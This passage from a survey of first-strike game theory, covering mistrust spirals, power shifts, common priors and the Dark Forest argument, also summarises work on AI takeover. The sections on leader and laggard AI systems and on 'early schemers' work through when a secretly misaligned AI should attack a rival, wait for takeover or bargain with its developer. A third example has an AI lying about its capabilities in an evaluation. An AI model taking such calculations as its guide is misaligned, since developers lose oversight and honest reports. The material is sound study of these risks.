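If peace is worth 9.5, the groups in the example stay peaceful when they have few weapons and fight when they have more. Once they have enough weapons to destroy everything, it no longer matters who attacks first, so both motives for attacking disappear. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. This is plausible, but they do not test it against data on conflicts.

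Unequal strength can also favour peace. Suppose the winner of a war takes a prize worth 10, each side's chance of winning is its share of all weapons, and destruction reduces each side's payoff by 2. Surprise doubles the attacker's effective weapons and halves the victim's. With private readings, peace must be worth more than 9 if the two sides are equally strong, but only about 8 if one has nine times as many weapons as the other. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side would gain little by launching one. With shared knowledge, unequal strength instead raises the value needed from 6 to 7.7, because only the stronger side's temptation to attack matters.

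The weaker side must still be able to do some damage. If it could do none, a surprise attack would be worth 9.7 to the stronger side, and peace would be harder to sustain than between equal sides.

Outside intervention raises a similar problem. Outsiders who will stop a war only after some delay make starting one less painful, so in the model with shared knowledge, a late intervention is worse than none. With private readings, the prospect of rescue also makes it less dangerous to be caught off guard. This can outweigh the first effect, most clearly when a surprise attack puts its victim further and further behind. If the victim could soon hit back effectively, only an early intervention helps.

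Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game of fear, so that states decide in every period whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The fear of being left behind still pushes them to arm, but they now also fear setting off an arms race that would not otherwise have happened, which may lead even aggressive states to hold off. Balsgaard offers this as an explanation for why so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. The model also surprisingly implies that more pacifists, states that never arm whatever others do, can make cooperation less likely. Although pacifists calm everyone else in a single round, in repeated play they give aggressive states a better chance of arming without provoking a response.

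### How spirals of mistrust end

Lasting peace is fragile if an agent can mistake restraint for a strike. Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat their sequential game, with the two agents alternating who moves first. The agents can mistake restraint for a strike, but never a strike for restraint. To keep the analysis simple, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the agents care only about the current round, so the rounds are connected only by what the agents have learned about each other.

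If both agents can see when one has misread the other, two normal agents eventually settle into permanent peace. An agent whose restraint looked like a strike understands why its counterpart has turned hostile, so it does not take the hostility as evidence of a bad type. It keeps holding back until the counterpart reads its restraint correctly.

If only the agent that misreads a move knows what it saw, a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict. Suppose the chance of a bad type is 20 per cent, agents misread restraint 10 per cent of the time, and g = 0.5 and l = 1 as before. An agent moving first holds only if it puts the chance of a bad type below 44 per cent. One apparent strike in the first round raises the second agent's estimate to 71 per cent, so it strikes in the next round. The first agent cannot tell whether it is being punished for a strike it never made. Its estimate rises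 to 57 per cent, and it strikes too. From then on, both strike in every round. Because normal and bad types behave alike, neither agent learns anything that could end the conflict.

A conflict can end when agents forget its origin. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider groups whose members know only the other side's latest move, so they can see that they are in a conflict but not how it began. The more rounds in which an accident could have started the conflict, the less an agent can infer from it about the other side. In the example, the estimate falls to 42 per cent after four rounds, low enough for a normal agent to try peace again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to the civil wars in Colombia, which repeatedly stopped and restarted from the 1850s.

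Making mistakes rarer has a limited effect, because each apparent strike then becomes much stronger evidence of a bad type. If agents misread restraint only 1 per cent of the time, they wait 30 rounds after an apparent strike before trying peace again. The share of rounds with a strike between normal agents falls from 23 to 14 per cent, and it would stay near 13 per cent even if mistakes became vanishingly rare. This casts doubt on Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals are rare. Conflict between normal agents disappears only if the initial suspicion shrinks as well.

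### When the counterpart is growing stronger

Patience and good information do not help if the agent's main concern is its counterpart's future strength. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), two states share a stream of benefits, and each knows everything about the other. Either can fight for the whole stream, but a war destroys part of it, so some division would always leave both better off than fighting. They may still fight if one state is growing stronger, because that state cannot commit to honouring today's division once it is strong.

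Suppose the stream is worth 1 per period and a war would destroy 20 per cent of it. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning now, but will soon have a 70 per cent chance. The declining state can secure an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period by fighting now. Once the balance has shifted, the rising state can secure 0.56 by force and so will leave its opponent at most 0.44. The rising state would promise 0.48 to avoid a war now, but the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

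In general, war follows if the increase in what the rising state can secure by force is larger than the surplus that the two would save by not fighting. For very patient states this becomes

Δ(1 − x) > x,

where Δ is the rise in the probability of winning and x is the fraction that war destroys. With x = 0.2, the shift must be more than 25 percentage points. A slower rise spread over many periods need not cause a war, because the change in each period could stay below the limit.

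Patience makes war more likely here. The rising state can offer the declining state everything in the first period as compensation. In the example, this is enough to prevent an attack if the declining state values each period at less than about 93 per cent of the one before. A more patient declining state will attack, because it cares more about the worse division that will follow. In the model of Chassang and Padró i Miquel, patience had the opposite effect because the balance of power was not expected to change.

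Powell argues that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem. A state that decides not to attack gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Suppose two equal states would each win 65 per cent of the time by attacking first. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stream, attacking first is worth 0.52 of the original stream to either state, and no division can give both that much.

More information can even lead to a strike. Powell points out that Britain became more certain in 1939 that it could not satisfy Hitler, and that this made it more willing to fight. Such cases are hard to explain with models in which war results only from uncertainty.

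A shift in power also makes learning less useful. In the opening illustration, if the loss from striking rises from 4 to 7 by the time the agent learns the truth, the expected loss from waiting rises from 7π to 8.5π. Waiting is then better than striking immediately only if π is below 47 per cent. If striking late caused as great a loss as being struck, the agent would gain nothing by learning.

Buying off a rival can make matters worse if the payment makes the rival stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. But if strength grows smoothly with wealth, a series of small, short-term deals may still avoid a war.

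The source of the rival's growth matters too. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes an argument made with Alexandre Debs that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, not from economic growth. A state will not make such an investment if others can see it, because it knows they would attack. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is investing. An agent that could observe its rival's investments would have less reason to strike early, even without knowing the rival's aims.

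### Leaders and laggards among AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to advanced AI systems that seek power. In their model, one system (the leader) reaches the ability to attack or defend before another (the laggard). The leader's attack permanently disables the laggard unless the laggard has completed a defence. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

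Suppose the leader needs 6 days to prepare an attack, the laggard needs 3 days to prepare a defence, and the lag is 60 days. The leader can attack on day 6, but the laggard will not be safe until day 63. If the attack instead takes 30 days to prepare and the lag is only 15 days, the laggard is safe on day 18 and the attack fails. The time each system takes to become capable doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same for both.

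The model has no stage for learning, but its condition shows how long a leader could wait before attacking. In the 60-day case, the leader could spend 57 days studying the laggard and still attack in time. A long lead therefore makes an attack more likely to succeed but also removes the need to hurry. A leader with a short or uncertain lead has less time to find out whether it needs to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. If a failed attack were no worse than no attack, any chance of success would be enough to justify attacking. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the leader greatly prefers eliminating its rival to living with it, which would not be true of a security-seeker.

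Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. A laggard's attack succeeds only if the attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, which is impossible in the 60-day case. An agent that thinks it has an even chance of being the leader can therefore expect at best an even chance of success in that case, and it may be disabled while preparing its attack. Having more rivals also makes an attack less attractive. An attacker with an independent 92 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 66 per cent chance of defeating them all.

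Uncertainty leads agents to defend themselves here, rather than strike as everyone did in the uniform example of the Hobbesian trap, because this model includes a defence that works against any attacker. If defence takes longer than attack, this protection may come too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because a defender is unlikely to find the same flaw as its attacker. The advantage may pass to defenders when they can find and fix most of their flaws.

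The model also leaves out repeated encounters and bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend leaving out bargaining by arguing, much as Powell does, that a leader could accept concessions from a laggard and then attack it anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give a leader a reason to keep its word.

### An AI system that expects to be replaced

An AI system may also lose power to its own successor. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 per cent chance of taking control. If such a system waits, its developer will probably replace it with a more capable model. Waiting helps the system only if its replacement will share its goals.

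The post argues that this is unlikely. According to a passage from it that a reader quotes in the comments at Redwood Research, if training picks each system's goals more or less at random from the many that fit good performance, two misaligned systems will rarely have the same goals. Some systems may also care specifically about themselves, and a successor that inherited this preference would care about itself, not its predecessor. The early system could try to give its successor the goals it wants, but its developer already tried to do this with the early system and failed.

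A system in this position might do better to reveal its misalignment in return for something it wants. Suppose full control is worth 100 to it and failure is worth nothing. If striking now has a 1 per cent chance of success, it is worth 1. If the system's successor has a 30 per cent chance of taking control and a 10 per cent chance of sharing its goals, waiting is worth 3. The system should then accept any credible offer worth more than 3. If the chance of shared goals were 50 per cent, waiting would be worth 15, and the developer would have to offer more than that.

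The estimate of shared goals is therefore crucial but uncertain. One commenter objects that misaligned systems might converge on similar values after reflection, even if each is unsure of its own values now. Another points out that an early system could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better deal. The deal also requires the system to trust its developer somewhat and to want something the developer can provide without giving up much. A system that could probably take control by itself would have little reason to accept.

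Expected replacement can also weaken restraint between AI systems. In the example based on Chassang and Padró i Miquel, agents with private readings would hold back only if they expected more than nine rounds of peace. A system that expects to be retired after five rounds has too little to lose by breaking the peace, unless it also cares about what happens after it is gone.

### When each consideration favours waiting

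| Consideration | Favours waiting if | Works against waiting if |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the counterpart's aims | Telling evidence will probably arrive before a strike | An aggressor would probably strike first, or would leave the same evidence as a peaceful agent |
| A rival that is also learning | Coming second costs little, or a late strike is useless | Being first matters and there are many rivals |
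| Continued peace | The relationship will probably last and surprise adds little to a victim's losses | The relationship may end soon or a surprise attack would be crippling |
| Possible misreadings | Both sides can see the mistake, or an accident could easily have started the conflict | Mistakes stay private and initial suspicion is high |
| A change in relative power | The change is small compared with the cost of fighting, or favours the agent | The counterpart is rising fast and cannot bind itself |
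| A lead over a rival | The lead is long, or the agent is unsure that it leads and can defend itself | The lead is about to close |
| Replacement by a successor | The successor will probably share the agent's goals | The successor will probably have other goals, which favours a deal if a strike would fail |

An agent should check whether the balance of power is shifting before it relies on any of the other reasons to wait. Waiting can bring evidence and further gains from peace if both sides' strength is stable, but if the counterpart is quickly gaining strength, the evidence may come too late to be useful.

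## Agents without a shared prior, and reasoning about each other's beliefs

The equilibria in the earlier sections assume that both agents start from the same prior and that each knows this. AI agents from different developers may not meet this condition, which is called the common-prior assumption.

### What a shared prior does

A shared prior ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs because each agent knows that its counterpart is doing the same calculation with the same numbers. Without a shared prior, an agent would also need to know which prior its counterpart uses, which prior the counterpart thinks the agent uses, and so on.

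Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, state the condition exactly. Let a situation s include both the game and what each agent believes about it, and let Bᵢ(s′ | s) be the probability that agent i gives to situation s′ when the true situation is s. The agents' beliefs are consistent if a single distribution P satisfies

P(s′) = Σ P(s) · Bᵢ(s′ | s)

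for every agent and every s′, where the sum runs over all s. Agents with consistent beliefs disagree only because they have observed different things. The condition is very demanding. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook result that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs, which means roughly that beliefs picked at random would almost never satisfy it.

The assumption was controversial from the start. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, report from a conversation with Reinhard Selten that the dispute was over whether players could know the true distribution of types in advance. The survey *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) mentions the argument that people who have always received the same information might reasonably share a prior, but objects that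 everyone would then have had identical beliefs at some moment, contrary to the Bayesian view of belief.

Garrido-Merchán equates the common prior for AI agents with the distribution from which their training tasks are drawn. On that reading, two copies of a model trained on the same simulated encounters might nearly share a prior. Agents trained by rival developers on different data, against different simulated opponents, have no such common source.

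### How different priors start a fight

Suppose two agents both have c = 4, with d = 10 and µ = 1. The first puts the probability that the other will strike, p, at 0.2, so its cutoff is 2.8 and it holds. The second puts p at 0.4, so its cutoff is 4.6 and it strikes. The first loses 10 and the second loses 3. Neither is an aggressor, and each would have got 0 if both had held.

Fairly similar priors can produce this difference, even when each agent solves its own game correctly. In this example, each agent assumes that its counterpart shares its prior. If the first agent thinks costs are uniform between 0 and 14, its equilibrium value of p is 0.2. If the second thinks they are uniform between 0 and 11.5, its value is 0.4.

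The outcome also depends on what the agents know about each other's priors. Suppose the first agent learns the second's prior, but the second still assumes that their priors match. The first agent now expects the second to use a cutoff of 4.6, which raises the first agent's p to 0.33 and its cutoff to 3.96. The first agent still holds, but only narrowly, and the second still strikes.

If both priors are common knowledge, the cutoffs x and y of the first and second agents must satisfy

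x = 1 + 9y/14 and y = 1 + 9x/11.5,

which gives x ≈ 3.31 and y ≈ 3.59. Both agents now hold. They still disagree about the range of costs, but the second agent knows that its counterpart is less fearful than it had assumed, so it has less to fear itself. The first agent's cutoff has risen from 2.8, however, so a version of it with a cost of 3 would now strike.

### The prior selection problem

Principals, the people or organisations that deploy AI agents, have difficulty giving separately deployed agents compatible priors. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems call this the prior selection problem. Several priors may be reasonable when there is little evidence about an unfamiliar agent's aims, and a prior that works well against one counterpart may be disastrous against another.

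Having different priors is a separate problem from choosing among equilibria. Two agents in a stag hunt agree about the game, but one may expect mutual restraint and the other mutual striking. In the example with different priors, each prior leads to only one equilibrium, so neither agent has to choose between equilibria. They fail because they are solving different games. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since agents with the same prior may still expect different equilibria.

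The same failure can occur with threats. Suppose the target of a threat loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target does best to give in if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the threatener has committed itself. A threatener that puts this chance at 40 per cent, and assumes that the target agrees, will commit itself and expect the target to give in. If the target puts the chance at 20 per cent, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out a threat that it never expected to use. Agreement on either figure would have prevented this, because at 40 per cent the target would have given in, and at 20 per cent the threatener would not have committed itself.

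Principals could agree on a prior before deployment, or on a rule for deriving one from data that both can see. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would be less reliable, because the target of a threat gains by understating how seriously it takes the threat. A shared prior is also not enough if it is too pessimistic. For example, two agents that both thought costs were uniform between 0 and 10 would both strike.

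### Modelling beliefs about beliefs

An equilibrium can exist without a common prior, as it does when the agents openly disagree about costs. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) examines when such equilibria exist in general, using a weaker condition on beliefs. The condition is roughly that no agent gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under a shared reference distribution.

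Foxabbott and colleagues doubt that such equilibria predict behaviour well. They extend multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are graphs that link chance events, agents' decisions and payoffs. In their version, each agent has its own diagram of the game and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, about those agents' beliefs, and so on.

Their example is an AI system that misunderstands an evaluation. A human wants to know whether the system reports its capabilities honestly, and can already see what those capabilities are. The system thinks that the human cannot see them and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. Its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise, so when its capabilities are high, it reports that they are low. The human sees the lie and does not deploy it. The human gets 0 and the system gets −1, whereas an honest report would have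 given each of them 1.

No common prior could produce both the system's beliefs and the human's. The system is certain that its mistaken view is common knowledge, so it gives the true situation a probability of zero whatever happens. A common prior would also have to give the true situation a probability of zero, which is incompatible with the human's certainty about it.

Nash equilibrium is a poor fit for agents without a shared prior. It requires each agent to respond optimally to the other's plan, but it does not require the other's plan to make sense given what the agent thinks the other believes. In one Nash equilibrium of the example, the human plans to act at random in the game that only the system believes in. The human expects to lose nothing by this, being sure that they are not in that game, but the system has no reason to expect random behaviour from a rational human.

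Foxabbott and colleagues therefore limit the agents' beliefs about each other to a finite depth. At the lowest level, an agent treats its counterpart's behaviour as fixed and chooses its best response. The agent one level up responds to that choice, and so on up to the actual agents. The method assumes that each agent has a specific belief about how its counterpart reasons, and the result may depend on the behaviour assumed at the lowest level.

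The table shows the agent's cutoff at each depth for two starting guesses when this is applied to the payoff table, with d = 10, µ = 1 and costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 14.

| Depth of reasoning | Starting guess: the counterpart strikes half the time | Starting guess: the counterpart never strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.54 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 2.06 |
| No limit | 2.80 | 2.80 |

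With the first guess, an agent with a cost of 4 strikes at depths 1 and 2 but holds at depth 3. With the second, it holds at every depth. Deeper reasoning therefore moves an agent toward holding if it starts out too fearful, and toward striking if it starts out too trusting.

### Inferring the counterpart's type from its behaviour

An agent that meets its counterpart repeatedly can try to learn its type. In the method that Albrecht and colleagues study, the agent starts with a list of possible types and a prior probability for each. A type is a program that gives the probability of every action after any history. The agent updates its probabilities for the types as it observes the counterpart's actions, and plans its own actions accordingly. The counterpart need not share the prior or reason in the same way.

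If the counterpart's type is fixed and on the list, and the agent has not ruled it out in advance, the agent's predictions eventually become accurate. The agent may still never identify the type. For example, two types might both hold for as long as the agent holds, but respond differently to a strike. An agent that always holds cannot tell them apart, but does not need to.

The prior can have a lasting effect even if the agent learns quickly. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 simple two-player games, each repeated for 100 or 10,000 rounds. The agent often identified its counterpart's type within three to five rounds, but the choice of prior still affected its long-run payoff. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the counterpart adapted to those moves. If an opening move can disable the counterpart, the agent cannot correct a mistaken opening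 move through later learning.

A list of possible types is more dangerous when it omits the counterpart's true type. Suppose an agent's list contains only an aggressor that strikes in the first round and a peaceful type that never strikes. After one quiet round, the agent is certain that its counterpart is peaceful, even if the counterpart is a third type that waits five rounds before striking. Updating only compares the types on the list with each other, so the agent cannot learn from it that every type on the list is wrong.

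Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. The agent compares the counterpart's actions with actions simulated from the type it assumes, and rejects that type if the difference is too large to be due to chance. It can then try a new list of types or fall back on a cautious default, such as maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the payoff table, the cautious default is to strike whenever c is below d. With c = 4, the worst result of striking is −4 and the worst of holding is −10. Learning favours holding only if the list is good and the agent can survive its early mistakes.

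Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a more hopeful result for language-model agents, which does not require a common prior. If each agent's prior gives some weight to how the other will really play, a condition called a grain of truth, and the agents learn and respond well enough, their behaviour eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. But the proof covers games that repeat forever and excludes some games with strongly opposed interests. It guarantees nothing about how the agents behave in the first few rounds, and the equilibrium they reach may not be peaceful.

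### Minimising regret

An agent may know which types its counterpart could be but have no basis for assigning them probabilities. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012) propose in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* that such an agent should minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent gets and the most it could have got if it had known the counterpart's type.

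With d = 10, µ = 1 and c = 4, an agent that holds against a striker gets −10 when it could have got −4, so its regret is 6. An agent that strikes a counterpart that holds gets −3 when it could have got 0, so its regret is 3. If the agent must pick one action outright, it should strike. More generally, it should hold only if d − c is smaller than c − µ, that is, if

c > (µ + d)/2,

which is 5.5 here. This is also the threshold for agents with nearly identical costs, and for an agent that thinks a strike is as likely as not.

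Hyafil and Boutilier prove that if agents can randomise, every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which each agent minimises its worst-case regret, given the others' plans. With the payoffs in the table, that equilibrium can be one in which every agent strikes. Suppose each agent knows only that its counterpart is either a committed aggressor or a security-seeker with a cost of 4. A security-seeker with a cost of 4 would strike two times in three even if it expected other security-seekers to hold, because this makes its expected regret 2 whichever type it faces. But it prefers to strike whenever p, the chance that its counterpart strikes, is above one third. Each security-seeker can foresee that the other will strike at least two times in three, so both always strike.

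The rule uses no probabilities, so it doesn't matter how rare aggressors are. With a shared prior, the same security-seekers could hold as long as aggressors made up at most a third of the population. Minimising regret favours holding only if the agent can rule out aggressors or finds striking almost as bad as being struck. In this example, the loss from striking would have to be at least 7.75, and even then security-seekers would sometimes strike. The method also requires the agents to agree on which types are possible, so it relaxes the common-prior assumption without removing it.

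### Two simulated civilisations

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates agents that reason about each other's beliefs without assuming an equilibrium. The agents are civilisations in space that cannot communicate, but the paper also applies its conclusions to ceasefires and wars on Earth.

Two civilisations sit at known places on a square map. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A higher level lets a civilisation observe and attack over a greater distance. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a target that is within range and weaker than the attacker, and the target then starts over. Each civilisation sees only a noisy signal of the other's technology, and hiding weakens a civilisation's own signal.

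A civilisation's payoff falls by 1 if the other destroys it. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation selfish if attacking does not reduce its payoff, and weakly universalist if attacking reduces it by 0.1. This reduction mostly represents moral reluctance. A civilisation at the first level of reasoning assumes that its rival acts at random. At the second level, it assumes that its rival is a first-level reasoner, and it also considers what that rival believes.

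In the first experiment, Kuusela and Roy varied the payoff from attacking over 100 steps. When attacking brought a small benefit, about half of all actions were attacks, because a strong civilisation kept destroying a weak one. When attacking reduced the attacker's payoff, there were very few attacks.

They then examined a strong civilisation that expects a weaker one to overtake it. The table gives the strong civilisation's choice.

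| Situation | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking is free for both | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| Attacking costs both 0.1, and each knows this | Attacks more often the surer it is that its rival will overtake it | Never attacks |
| Attacking costs both 0.1, but each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is free for the other | Not applicable | Attacks in up to about 23 per cent of runs |

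In the second row, the first-level civilisation attacks because a rival that acts at random might overtake and destroy it. The second-level civilisation expects its rival to be rational. After overtaking, a rational rival would have nothing to fear from the strong civilisation and no reason to spend resources attacking it, so the strong civilisation can safely leave the rival alone. In the third row, the danger returns because a selfish rival might attack after overtaking.

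The 23 per cent figure has a margin of error of just under 25 percentage points, so on its own it is compatible with almost no attacks. But when the strong civilisation was most confident that its rival would overtake it, all four estimates were between 14 and 23 per cent. When the civilisations knew each other's costs, all 16 estimates were zero. The difference is therefore probably real, although its size is very uncertain. The weaker civilisation also hid more often when it was unsure of its rival's intentions, in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of runs, compared with at most 8 per cent when it knew them.

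These results support only part of the paper's title. Uncertainty about intentions did lead to attacks, but higher-order reasoning had the opposite effect in the one case where Kuusela and Roy could isolate it. In that case, moving from the first level of reasoning to the second eliminated attacks between civilisations that disliked attacking. They did not test uncertain intentions at the first level, where a rival's intentions make no difference because it acts at random. In the third row, the attack rate also did not clearly depend on the higher-order part of the strong civilisation's reasoning, which is what it thought its rival believed.

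The strong civilisation's motive for attacking is preventive, because the weaker one cannot attack successfully until it has overtaken its rival. For this reason, the attacks are also not quite a Hobbesian trap. Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that their civilisations also know of each other's existence and location, which real ones might not.

With the payoffs in the table, deeper reasoning about a counterpart can make agents more likely to strike. Suppose costs are uniform between 0 and 8, with d = 10 and µ = 0.4, and an agent starts from Kuusela and Roy's assumption that its counterpart acts at random, which here means striking half the time. At the first level of reasoning, 65 per cent of types strike, rising to 83 per cent at the second and all types at the third. If costs instead range from 0 to 14, the same starting assumption leads to fewer strikes at each successive level.

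## Third parties that an agent has not observed

The models in the earlier sections mostly contain two agents, and when they include an outsider, such as a provocateur, both agents know about it. An agent on an open network cannot be sure that it has detected every other party. A party it has not noticed may punish a strike, attack whoever survives the strike, or help the agent.

### The three-way duel

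A third party can make restraint worthwhile even when everyone's aims are known. In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott describe three marksmen who fire in turn until only one is left. The first hits with probability 1/3, the second with probability 2/3, and the third every time, though any of them may choose to miss.

Suppose the first marksman, who is the weakest, misses on purpose. The second then fires at the third, the more dangerous of the two opponents. With probability 2/3 the shot hits, and the weakest gets the first shot in a duel with the second, which the weakest wins with probability 3/7. With probability 1/3 the shot misses, the third kills the second, and the weakest has one chance to hit the third. The probability that the weakest survives is therefore

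2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63.

| First shot of the weakest marksman | Probability of surviving |
|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 25/63, or 40% |
| Fires at the strongest | 59/189, or 31% |
| Fires at the middle one | 50/189, or 26% |

Firing at the strongest marksman is worse because a hit leaves the weakest facing the second marksman, who then shoots first. Hitting the second marksman is fatal because the strongest shoots next and never misses. The strongest survives with probability only 2/9 because the second fires at the strongest before the strongest gets a turn.

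Whether it helps to miss on purpose depends on how the next shooter is chosen. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* compares two versions of a three-person duel between marksmen who hit 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. If they fire in a fixed order, the weakest should miss on purpose until one of the others is hit. If a lottery picks who fires next, missing no longer guarantees the first shot in the final duel, and the weakest should fire at the strongest.

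Three marksmen who never miss and have unlimited ammunition will all hold their fire, because whoever kills one opponent becomes the target of the other. If there are only two, the first to fire wins. Suppose one such marksman faces another and cannot see whether there is a third, although the opponent can. The marksman survives only by holding fire if there is a third, and only by firing if there is not. The marksman should therefore fire only if the probability of a third marksman is below 50 per cent.

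### The Dark Forest argument

Most writing about strikes and unseen third parties concerns civilisations in space. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares the universe to a forest of hidden hunters who keep silent and shoot any other hunter they find. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) reconstructs the argument from the novel's two axioms and five further conditions, and checks the mathematics by computer.

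| Premise | Role in the argument | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival comes first | No gain from contact can outweigh extinction | Moral principles or other goals may justify some risk |
| Civilisations grow but resources are finite | Strangers are potential rivals | Nothing in the formal model, which never uses it |
| No authority can enforce agreements | Treaties offer no protection | Sufficiently likely punishment makes waiting better |
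| Nobody can verify a stranger's aims | Peaceful messages carry no information | A stranger known to be peaceful is no reason to strike |
| Messages take years | Cooperation cannot build up through repeated dealings | The threat of retaliation can sustain peace |
| Technology can advance suddenly | A weak stranger may soon be dangerous | Only strangers that are already hostile matter |
| Striking first improves the chance of survival | Attack can serve as defence | A strike that always fails only wastes resources |

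In the novel, a "chain of suspicion", in which each side fears the other's fear, turns any doubt into certainty. Ou finds that this happens only if enough civilisations would strike at each level of fear, which is consistent with the earlier results on how fear spreads.

Let q be the probability that a strike destroys its target, and M the loss from being destroyed. A civilisation that holds against a striker loses qM on average, which is d in the payoff table. One that strikes first is safe if its strike succeeds, but if the strike fails, the target hits back. Its expected loss, c in the table, is therefore (1 − q)qM plus the loss from launching the strike itself. The table's µ is zero.

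If the strike itself uses very few resources, then under the strike rule a civilisation should strike only if the probability that the other will strike is above 1 − q. M cancels out because extinction threatens a civilisation whether it strikes or holds. The enormous stakes therefore hardly affect the decision, even though they seem to be the strongest reason to strike.

If strikes succeed with probability q = 0.7, peaceful civilisations can refrain from striking as long as no more than 30 per cent of civilisations strike regardless. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, and it is risk-dominant if strikes succeed often enough. When 10 per cent of civilisations strike regardless, the success rate must be above 45 per cent for mutual striking to be risk-dominant.

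This analysis assumes that both civilisations have found each other, which may be uncommon. Ou simulated 100 civilisations, about 10 per cent of them hostile, in which strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Striking should have been the safer choice, but the rate of striking among the non-hostile civilisations fell to 2 per cent or less in all 12 runs. Most of a striker's targets had not yet found it, so a strike rarely prevented an attack, and failed or visible strikes revealed the striker.

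### One stranger or a multitude

Philosophers disagree about whether first contact would be a Hobbesian trap. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) doubt that humans could understand an alien message. They start from a two-player model of the Cold War in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and argue that without communication the same reasoning favours striking first, but that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should.

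Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that a nearby civilisation would suggest that civilisations are common and that there are probably many others humans have not observed. Since none has attacked Earth, something may be stopping them. If both sides of a first contact reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack and they would avoid the trap.

The argument does not require knowing what stops potential attackers, but the reason affects how much reassurance it gives. If they fear punishment by witnesses, the same fear should restrain a newly discovered neighbour. If they have not found Earth, their past inaction is little evidence of what a neighbour would do after contact. The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because humans would not be around to notice it if an attack had already succeeded.

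*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about who the players are. The Cold War game has only two, while the reply to it relies on many others without specifying how they would behave. The paper also reports an earlier argument by Janne Korhonen that explicitly includes such third parties. An attacker must identify its target, hit it, destroy it, and be right that no undetected civilisation will retaliate. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of each, and the four are independent, its chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

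Having more witnesses does not guarantee punishment, because each may wait for another to act. Suppose that one witness is enough to punish, and that a witness who acts loses a fifth of what the punishment is worth to each of them. In the standard equilibrium of this game, the probability that somebody acts is 96 per cent with two witnesses and falls towards 80 per cent as their number grows.

### When nobody knows the list is complete

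Dam calls a roster of agents open if no agent can know that it has found everyone. Most models in the earlier sections have closed rosters, including Kuusela and Roy's simulation, in which each civilisation knows where the other is. Dam asks how far conclusions drawn from a closed roster still hold when the roster is open.

In Dam's model, an agent has located a counterpart close enough to respond in the next step. The agent wants only to survive as long as possible. It can strike the counterpart in every step until the counterpart is gone, collaborate with it, or do neither. Agents it has not observed may attack it, help it, or strike the counterpart, and their actions may depend on which option it chooses.

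The value of a course is the expected number of steps at whose start the agent still exists. Suppose that one course would be better than another if no unseen agent acted. It remains better in expectation, whatever else the agent believes, exactly when the probability that an unseen agent acts is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Here n is the number of steps after the first, and must be at least two. The variable a is the probability that the agent survives a step in which nobody attacks it. The margin m is the number of extra steps that the agent would expect from the better course if no unseen agent acted.

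The formula compares what the better course gains in a closed world with the most that it could lose in an open one. Nobody attacks the agent in the first step, and no attack is certain to succeed, so any course that the agent has not observed to be fatal gives it more than 1 + a steps. No course can give it more than 1 + a + a(n − 1), which it approaches if somebody protects it almost perfectly in every later step. Unseen agents can therefore put the worse course ahead by almost a(n − 1) steps. They could do this by helping the agent only if it takes that course and attacking it only if it takes the other. If w is the probability that unseen agents act, the better course is sure to stay ahead only if

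(1 − w)m ≥ w · a(n − 1),

which gives the threshold.

### How much doubt a case for striking can bear

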